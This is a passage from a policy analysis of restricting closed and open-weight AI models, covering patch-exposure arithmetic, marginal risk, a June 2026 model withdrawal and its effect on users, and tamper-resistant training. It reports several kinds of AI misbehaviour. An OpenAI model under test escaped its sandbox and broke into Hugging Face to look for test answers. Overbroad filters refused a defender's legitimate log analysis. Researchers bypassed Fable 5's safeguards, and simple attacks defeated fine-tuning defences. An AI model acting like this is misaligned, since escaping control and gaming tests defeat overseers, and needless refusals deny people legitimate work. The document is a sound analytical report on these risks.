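Critics can fairly object that the organizations where attacks would do the most harm are often the least able to patch their systems within a few months. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the manufacturer can change, or contracts that forbid interruptions. jyn adds that some critical systems need a technician on site, and that patching Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. If τ is 36 months, a four-month lag leaves 89% of exposure in place.

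One benefit of a lag is that it gives attackers less time. Suppose they gain the ability when the lag ends and defenders keep working at the same pace. The total exposure from then on is τe^(−L/τ), compared with τ if there had been no lag. For the slow sector, a four-month lag reduces the total from 36 to 32.2 months of full exposure, a saving of 3.8. The fast sector, with a τ of 3 months, saves only 2.2, because it would have closed most of its flaws soon anyway. This total is a useful measure if attackers strike gradually. If they can hit every exposed system in the first week, the 89% of the slow sector's exposure that remains when the lag ends matters more.

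Slow sectors can also take some steps faster than they can replace equipment. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, which help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. jyn suggests dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely, testing backups, and practising restarting everything from scratch. A hospital that can restore its records in a day is still vulnerable, but a successful attack does much less damage.

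Most of the organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June provide critical infrastructure. Membership gives their security teams the access that the exposure formula assumes, but not staff or permission to shut down a plant. jyn therefore wants governments to set deadlines for fixing known flaws and to pay for the work, especially in hospitals and local government.

The exposure formula depends only on the ratio L/τ, so halving τ has the same effect as doubling the lag. For a sector with a τ of 36 months and a lag of four months, either change would reduce the remaining exposure from 89% to 80%. Cutting τ also helps against the next threat, whereas the lag has to be extended again for each new ability.

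That matters because new threats keep appearing. Suppose a new model exposes a set of flaws of the same size every four months. A sector with a τ of 3 months would eventually face about 1.4 sets of flaws just after each release, most of them new. One with a τ of 36 months would face about 9.5 sets. A permanent four-month lead would give the slower sector only a short warning before each new set added to its backlog.

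Biological defences take even longer, since new vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles can take years to prepare. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers could clearly see the ability coming. Governments that started preparing then have had much more time than the lag between closed and open-weight models would give them. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to prepare ways to limit the spread of abilities that strongly favour attackers before those abilities appear, because a better model may not provide an adequate defence afterwards.

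## Whether restriction matters once a comparable open model exists

A restriction on a closed model can still prevent some harm after an open-weight model catches up, because some people whom the closed model refuses won't bother with the open-weight one, and others will use it and get worse results. The exposure calculations leave this out and count the restriction as worthless from that point on. The restriction also still hinders honest users, so it is worth keeping only if the harm it prevents outweighs that hindrance.

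### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a method for judging open-weight releases around it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
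3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also relied on marginal risk in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them at the time and advised the government to keep watching for risks. But it added that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because another one exists.

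Both works took closed models and older tools as the baseline and asked what an open-weight release would add. For a closed model whose abilities an open-weight model already matches, the comparison runs the other way. Suppose some people want to use the closed model for an attack, and each would succeed with probability p. The developer blocks them all. A share s of them switch to the open-weight model, where each succeeds with probability q. The restriction then prevents this share of the successful attacks:

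1 − s × q/p

If every blocked attacker switches to an equally good open-weight model, restricting the closed model prevents no successful attacks. If 70% switch and the rest give up, it prevents 30% of the attacks that would have succeeded. If the open-weight model also gives those who switch an 8% chance of success instead of 10%, it prevents 44%. Nobody has measured what share of attackers would switch. The share is presumably close to 100% for professional criminal groups and much lower for people acting on impulse, so a restriction kept in place after open-weight models catch up mostly stops the less committed.

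### The bypass behind the June 2026 withdrawal

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about marginal risk in June 2026, although neither used the term. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

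Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the marginal risk of what the Amazon researchers obtained was close to zero, since anyone could already get it from a downloaded model.

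Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which addresses only part of the concern. Someone who gets past a filter on an easy task might also get past it on a hard one, where no open-weight model could help. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. It said it had set Fable 5's filter to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass worked only on requests within that margin.

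Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. In the draft, severity depends on how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is marginal risk, and the second covers the concern about harder tasks. On this scale, the same bypass becomes less severe as open-weight models improve, even if the closed model and its filter stay the same.

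The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on June 26 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

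### Whether users switched

Critics of restriction often argue that users will move to open-weight models and stay there. The withdrawal looks like a natural test of this, because Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on June 13, one day after the order, and published the weights on June 16. Lambert called the spread of GLM-5.2 during the ban "a severe economic dagger".

The best available data come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a personal blog post that counted the text users sent to each developer's models through OpenRouter. The Anthropic token counts for the first and third weeks were calculated from the post's shares and totals.

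| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | About 4.6 trillion | 0% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 5.95 trillion | 0% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | About 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 5.63 trillion | 6.7% |

The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's share. But the zeros in its weekly shares are wrong, because those shares seem to count only GLM-5.2. The post's own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. With both models included, Z.ai's share still rose very fast, from between 1% and 2% to between 7% and 8%.

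It is much less clear that GLM-5.2's users came from Anthropic. Anthropic's traffic in the last week was 5% lower than in the week of Fable 5's release, but more than a fifth higher than in the week before the release. DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, lost 6.8 percentage points of share over the month, compared with Anthropic's 1.5. Some of GLM-5.2's users may have switched from another open-weight model.

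The timing also suggests that the withdrawal was not the main cause. From June 13 to 15, Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. GLM-5.1's traffic was between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual level. It jumped on June 16, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2. Two of the three days fell on a weekend, and people who had lost Fable 5 had little reason to choose GLM-5.1 when they could still use Claude Opus 4.8. But if the withdrawal alone had sent many people to Z.ai, traffic should have risen at least a little by Monday, June 15.

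GLM-5.2 grew quickly while Fable 5 was unavailable, but the data do not show that the withdrawal caused the growth, that anyone stayed away from Anthropic afterwards, or that attackers switched models. A well-reviewed new model at a low price would have gained users anyway. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, because the service lets them use many models through one account.

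Ordinary access controls should cause less switching than this. The order took the whole model away from everyone, whereas a filter typically affects a small share of requests and often passes them to another of the developer's models.

### What switching costs an attacker

Attackers can use a large open-weight model without owning the hardware to run it. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter soon after its release, so anyone with an account could try it. Defenders of restriction sometimes argue that few attackers can afford to run such a model, but that is true only of running it privately, which for GLM-5.2 takes about 380 GB of memory even when the model is compressed.

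A low price per token can overstate the saving from switching to an open model, because models differ in how much they write. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.8 uses 41,000 and GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. If GLM-5.2 cost a sixth as much per token as GPT-5.5, it would cost about 44% as much per task. It would still be cheaper, so price is unlikely to keep many attackers from switching to it.

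Using an outside host gives up privacy. The host can read the requests and close the account, much as a closed developer can. But in Epoch AI's tests on Firefox, no provider stopped GLM-5.3 from building exploits, so this check seems weak at present. An attacker who runs the model privately avoids it completely. One disadvantage of restriction is therefore that if a closed model refuses someone who then moves to a private copy of an open-weight one, no provider can observe what they do next. Some of that loss of oversight is unavoidable, because attackers who know that a developer keeps records have a reason to leave anyway.

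Skill is probably a larger obstacle than money. A long attack needs a scaffold suited to the model and someone who can recognise when the model has gone wrong. This is partly why s could stay below 1 for ordinary criminals, although ready-made tools will make switching easier.

Reliability on long tasks affects q/p instead. *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, an article by 赵 on a Chinese financial news site, compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 on two tests of long programming work. GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE and Opus 4.8 scored 75.1, but on the harder SWE-Marathon they scored 13.0 and 26.0. If attackers' chances of success with the two models differed by the same ratio as the SWE-Marathon scores, q/p would be 0.5, and restricting Opus 4.8 would prevent half of the successful attacks even if every attacker switched to GLM-5.2. Programming tests are only a rough guide to attacks,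 but GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 also did worst on long tasks in the cybersecurity tests.

Whether a comparable open model exists depends on the task. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in late June that open-weight progress had made the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos models irrelevant. That was premature for building exploits, where GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview. The claim became much more reasonable in late August, when GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, but by then Mythos 5 was well ahead of both. An open-weight release can make it pointless to restrict an older closed model, or one ability of a newer one, while leaving good reasons to restrict newer models' other abilities.

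### Defenders whom the safeguards refuse

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is the most cited example of safeguards that hindered a defender. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and moved between several internal clusters over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

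Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out from the log what the intruder had done. It first tried leading closed models through their developers' services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

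Hugging Face's technical timeline of July 27 identified the closed models, which the first disclosure had not named. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work".

The identity of the attacker complicates the usual lesson. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced and the company's usual filters off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected the test environment to package registries, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

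Hugging Face's attacker was a closed model in its developer's own laboratory, so no rule about which customers may use a model would have stopped it. Hugging Face did not know this when it wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own analysts were bound by one. The contrast was accurate, but the case did not involve criminals using open-weight models.

People drew different conclusions from the refusals. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Fortune that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. In its own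 disclosure, the company was more cautious, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The caution is justified. The accounts establish that safeguards blocked legitimate work during an emergency, but they don't give the time lost or compare GLM-5.2's analysis with what Claude would have produced. A filter that could distinguish reading logs from building exploits could also allow more log analysis while still blocking exploit work. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5's filter broad, and had broadened it again just over a week before the breach, so blocking legitimate work was a predictable result of its choice.

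Trusted access is the obvious remedy, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme after the incident, but defenders have to enrol before an emergency. OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face from July 9 to July 13, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days even for its quickest tier, introduced in October. Defenders with trusted access would also still have to send stolen credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face therefore advised defenders to vet a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines.

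GLM-5.2 thus weakened the case for restricting closed models and also made restriction less harmful, because defenders who were refused access could use GLM-5.2 instead. Both effects depend on the open-weight model being good enough for the task. Where it is not, neither attackers nor defenders have a substitute, and mistakes about whom to refuse do more damage.

The June withdrawal hurt defenders more than any filter did. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed a letter asking the government to reverse it. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that the order did nothing but take the best tools from the defenders who most needed them. They were largely right about Mythos 5, because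 only a small number of approved partners had been using it, so the order took it from defenders and hardly anyone else. The claim is too strong for Fable 5, because the public could use that model and someone might have found a more serious bypass.

Over time, restriction also limits who can anticipate new attacks. One security researcher told Axios that he uses the strongest models to learn which abilities attackers will have next. If only a few organisations can test those models, everyone else finds out about those abilities only when an open-weight model has them.

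### Concentration of power

Restriction can also give a few companies, or one government, control over who benefits from the best models. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that when the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, Sam Altman complied but objected to the government "picking winners and losers". Lambert worries that closed models could become 10 or 100 times better and be controlled by one or two companies, while governments ban open models.

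The objection that restricting a model gives its developer unfair power over users conflicts with the argument that open-weight models make restriction pointless. A company has little power over people who can download an equivalent model. If no equivalent is available, the restriction does give the company power, but it may also keep a dangerous ability from attackers. A critic can consistently make both arguments only about different abilities, for instance by calling the filter on finding simple flaws useless and the filter on advanced exploits unfair.

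For abilities that open-weight models still lack, the worry about power is serious, and a later open-weight release only partly resolves it. A bank that gets a model six months before its competitors can keep some of its advantage after they catch up. Better rules about who gets access would help more than removing restrictions entirely. Anthropic and the signatories of the June letter asked for a transparent process based on technical evidence. The June order did not follow such a process, and the letter Anthropic received gave no specific details of the government's concern.

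### Whether restriction misses the weak points

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes argues against restricting open-weight models. The paper doesn't directly address limits on closed models, but two of its arguments would apply to them.

Gomes argues that restriction leads to displacement, in which people who lose access to a supervised tool and get no supervised alternative move to unsupervised ones. The evidence comes from related fields. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. These cases make displacement plausible, but an employee who ignores an office rule risks less than someone planning an attack, and neither figure measures how often people refused by a closed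 model go on to use an open-weight one. Gomes also expects less displacement where people have a supervised alternative, which favours trusted access over a ban like the one in June.

The second argument is that fine-tuning is the real weak point. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of training through OpenAI's service were enough to undermine the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Closed models are therefore vulnerable too if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. But the developer can stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is now doing, while nobody can stop users from fine-tuning an open-weight model.

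Gomes would build controls into the hardware, using chips that can prove what they have been used for. One of the first proposed rules would require chips to keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. Gomes criticises European law for relying on similar size thresholds, because removing a model's refusals takes so little computation that it falls below them. The proposed rule would have the same gap unless its threshold were extremely low. Gomes also accepts that existing chips would stay in use for years without such controls. Those chips can already run GLM-5.3, so hardware rules could at best limit later models.

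### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

Some developers have written marginal risk into the safety frameworks that determine their safeguards. They revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. When it published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so under the framework, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

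Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in its 2025 versions. If a rival's model reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little risk. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of February 2025, adoption of its measures depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month had a comparable effect because its highest risk level applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which would exclude a model if people could already download an equally capable one.

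The reasoning behind these clauses can be sound. If nearly every attacker would switch to a rival's model that is just as good, a safeguard prevents almost nothing and still hinders people like Hugging Face's analysts. But how many attackers switch depends on what other developers do.

Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers are split evenly among five closed services with effective safeguards, and that an equally good open-weight model has none. If 70% of them switch to the open-weight model, 700 get help. If one closed service then drops its safeguards, all 200 of its users get help. Moving to another closed service is easier than setting up an open-weight model, so suppose 95% of the other 800 get help too, which brings the total to 960. If the other four services then drop their safeguards one after another, each adds only 10 more.

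For those four, relaxing restrictions makes little difference, as the clauses assume. The first service to relax causes most of the damage, but it might not notice, because only 60 of the extra 260 attackers who get help are its own customers. The other 200 come from its competitors. An open-weight release could lead a closed developer to be the first to relax.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out that first step if OpenAI counted other companies' customers. But OpenAI makes the judgement itself, and dropping safeguards would please many of its paying users. It could also easily find evidence that a rival's model is comparable. For example, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models on public science tests but was far behind them on CAISI's private programming test, so a developer that wanted to relax its safeguards could cite the science results.

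Another danger is that relaxed safeguards carry over to the next model. An open-weight model may match a developer's closed model from April, but the developer's June release may be far ahead of both. A clause would require the developer to restore the safeguards for the June model if it refers to a specific level of ability, but might not if it refers to a whole field, such as cybersecurity.

Anthropic has so far become more restrictive. After GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.2 and then paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve.

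## Restrictions on open-weight models themselves

If open-weight models weaken the controls on closed ones, an obvious response is to restrict the open-weight models too. Developers can delay releasing the weights, leave dangerous abilities out of the models, or make them harder to alter. Governments can regulate release, hosting or use. Most of these measures have to be applied before anyone downloads the weights. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so US and European authorities have little power over them.

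### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to selected users first and publishes the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters, 2026).

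When Z.ai announced the model on August 14, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It also added software that screens risky requests and monitors the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so the other protections work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them.

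Z.ai's testing partners included Tsinghua University, Nankai University and security companies such as Qi An Xin. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The severity of these flaws is unclear, because ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 as medium to high risk, while Axios describes a similar number as high or critical. Z.ai published these totals on the day of the announcement, so they don't cover its testing over the next two weeks.

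The delay also applied only to the full model's weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists GLM-5.3 as available to subscribers at launch, with plans starting at $18 a month. Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the permissive MIT licence on August 27, a day before it released the full model's weights.

### What the delay achieved

KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what Z.ai had achieved during the two-week delay. Later tests suggest the released model's safeguards were weak, since Fasano and colleagues got past them in most of their simulated attempts. But nobody has published the same test on the earlier version, so the extra training may still have improved the safeguards.

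Two weeks gave other defenders very little time. If they reduce their exposure with a time constant of 3 months, as in the earlier example of a company that repairs its own software, 86% of it remains after two weeks. With a time constant of 36 months, 99% remains.

A delay can also give outside testers a chance to examine a model while the developer can still change it. The main independent results on GLM-5.3 came too late for that. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, twenty days after the weights were released, and the security company Irregular's results followed in late October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed some complex attacks and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions. Moonshot AI left a shorter gap for Kimi K3, launching it as a service on July 16 and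 promising the weights by July 27, but UK AISI and CAISI managed to test it in between.

A staged release would protect more if the developer gave outsiders the model early and said beforehand which results would stop the release. No authority required Z.ai to do either. A short delay costs a developer little, because no other company can sell access to the model until the weights are out. A delay of several months would cost much more, since a rival might release a better model first.

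### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained some on ordinary data and others on data after an automatic filter removed text about dual-use biology (biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine). Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

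The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after training had withstood. But they could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Someone who has the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get around part of the protection.

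Filtering was less durable in the specialised protein models discussed earlier, where retraining with little compute undid it. Filtering probably works best when the removed data is hard to collect, and published protein sequences are easy to collect.

Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because so much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. GLM-5.3 also gained its extra hacking ability in post-training. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai trained the model on tasks that rewarded it for finding flaws, but had not aimed for such a large improvement in exploiting them. Filtering the pretraining text would not have removed those tasks.

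The equivalent precaution is to leave such tasks out of post-training, much as Moonshot AI cut back hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A user would then need resources like Z.ai's to train the ability back in. That is much harder than removing refusals, though a government or a large criminal group might manage it.

### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals permanent. A method called TAR simulates an attacker's retraining during the model's original training, and adjusts the weights so that the model keeps refusing after such an attack. Another method, SEAM, trains the model so that weight changes that would improve harmful answers make ordinary answers worse. An attacker who retrains the model then damages it.

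*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested both methods in May 2026 against two well-known attacks that need no retraining. The attacks raised the share of harmful requests that the protected models answered from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the test. TAR resisted the attacks better than SEAM. On one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM.

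These rates overstate what a single attempt achieves, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 variants of an attack worked. But someone who holds the weights can try every variant in private, so the rates are realistic for a determined user. The rates don't show how dangerous the answers were. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful, not whether it would work.

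Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to harmful knowledge that remains in the models. Their improved training method reduced the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%. The defences also tended to make models worse at following ordinary instructions, so developers have a commercial reason not to use them.

### Abilities locked behind a key

A third approach is to publish one set of weights that has extra abilities only for people with a secret key. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) call this a tiered language model in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. The key is a list of weights to swap with one another, and the downloaded model runs normally without it. An authorised user can use the key to rearrange about 5% of the weights, which gives the model the extra abilities.

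Rearranging the weights of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to prepare for the key from the start:

1. The developer trains both arrangements on ordinary text. Only errors made by the keyed arrangement change the movable 5%, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer then freezes the 95% and trains the movable weights on the restricted material, using the keyed arrangement.
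3. During this second stage, a penalty discourages changes in the public arrangement's behaviour.

The quantity minimised in the second stage is

L = L_private + βD

where L_private is the keyed model's error on the restricted material, D measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Preparing for the key adds about 5% to the cost of pretraining.

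The separation worked well on small models. After training on Spanish text, a 650-million-parameter model improved at Spanish only with the key. A 180-million-parameter model recalled all 400 invented facts with the key and none without it. The researchers also report that the lock resists attempts to extract the hidden abilities by fine-tuning, and that part of the key is not enough to open it.

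These tasks are stand-ins, because models this small have no seriously dangerous abilities to lock away. GLM-5.3 is more than 1,100 times the size of the largest model tested. Even if the method works at that scale, the lock cannot stop someone from teaching the public version a similar ability with other data. One authorised user could also leak the key, and the developer could not change it on copies already downloaded. The developer would have to choose key holders as carefully as in a trusted-access programme, but could not monitor their use because they would run the model on their own machines.

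### What Washington considered and declined

The US debate about Chinese open-weight models intensified after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Officials were considering procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage US companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to an Axios report summarised in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had examined adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List.

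A listing mainly restricts what US companies may supply to the listed firm, so it would not by itself stop anyone from downloading published weights. The department listed Z.ai, under its Chinese name Zhipu, in January 2025, and Americans could still download GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

On August 4, officials briefed AI companies on the voluntary testing framework that followed President Trump's June order. The framework covered only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to people familiar with it cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Chinese open-weight models were also exempt, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by the Chinese news site Guancha in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that officials might still review open-weight models later if their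 abilities jumped. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against the text.

If the accounts are right, the government gets early access to closed models, which their developers can still correct after release, but not to open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Excluding Chinese models is hard to avoid, since a voluntary US scheme gives the government no leverage over Chinese companies, but excluding US open-weight models was a choice. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the government wanted to support US open models and warned that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed.

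Part of the industry had lobbied for this outcome. Twenty-five signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic can lose customers to those models.

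Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation either. Zhou describes a narrower response that combines procurement bans, technical defences by US companies and support for US open-weight developers. That support had limits, since the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

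Procurement bans can protect government systems from faults or hidden behaviour in a foreign model, but they do little to prevent misuse. Even a complete US ban would mainly restrict law-abiding companies and researchers, while criminals in other countries could keep using the model.

### How existing laws treat open weights

None of the rules in the table forbids developers to publish weights.

| Rules | What they cover | Treatment of open weights |
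|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Freely licensed models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same duties as for closed models |
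| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier models from developers above the same revenue threshold | Same duties as for closed models |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | Don't cover weights published only for users abroad |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Below that level, Article 53 exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The European Commission's guidelines limit this exemption to models with genuinely free licences. GLM-5.3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires very large companies to pass a security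 review before hosting it.

SB 53's definition of deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify, so publishing weights falls under the same rules as offering the model as a service. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the RAISE Act has similar requirements. But neither law lets officials block a release, and a developer can write a framework that permits open weights.

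Thresholds based on computation may also miss capable open-weight models. A common estimate of the computation C used in training is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token. By this formula, it would reach the EU threshold after about 42 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 420 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion. GLM-5.3 is therefore probably far below California's threshold and may be below the EU's, depending on how much computation its extensive post-training used. The European Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, but it has to notice them first.

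Chinese rules focus on political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Beijing's draft export controls could restrict downloads by foreigners, but they are meant to control technology.

### Takedowns and developers abroad

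Governments can also pressure the sites that distribute weights. For GLM-5.3, they would have had to act within days. By September 6, nine days after the release, Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and 37 compressed versions. The counter does not measure separate users or complete copies. But if only one download in a thousand had left a complete copy, 410 copies would exist outside the site, and any of them could be copied again.

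Model weights can leak even when only a small group receives them. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A developer running a staged release should therefore keep the weights and give its partners access through a hosted service.

Rules for hosting companies are more practical, because most people can't easily run a model of GLM-5.3's size themselves. A government could require hosts to check their customers' identities, keep records and filter dangerous requests. Filtering tools already exist, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images. Such rules would mostly stop people without much money or skill. KIberblick calculated that a Mac Studio costing a little over €10,000 could only just load a compressed version of GLM-5.3, and nobody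 can force the computer's owner to run a filter.

National rules have the same weakness when the developer is abroad. The EU Act applies to foreign developers who offer models in the EU, and the Commission can fine them or order a model's recall. A fine matters to a company that wants European customers, but a recall order cannot remove copies from private machines. China's government has the most direct power to stop Z.ai or Moonshot AI from publishing weights. If it used that power, developers in other countries could still release their own weights, so a lasting restriction would need agreement among all the governments whose companies can build such models.

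### The case for leaving open weights unrestricted

Supporters of open weights argue that restrictions would certainly do great harm to honest users, including researchers, and add little security. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that some safety research, including some of the institute's own, is impossible without the weights. Kuo and colleagues had to alter the models to show that existing defences were fragile. If only a few companies could do such work, the public would know less about whether safeguards hold.

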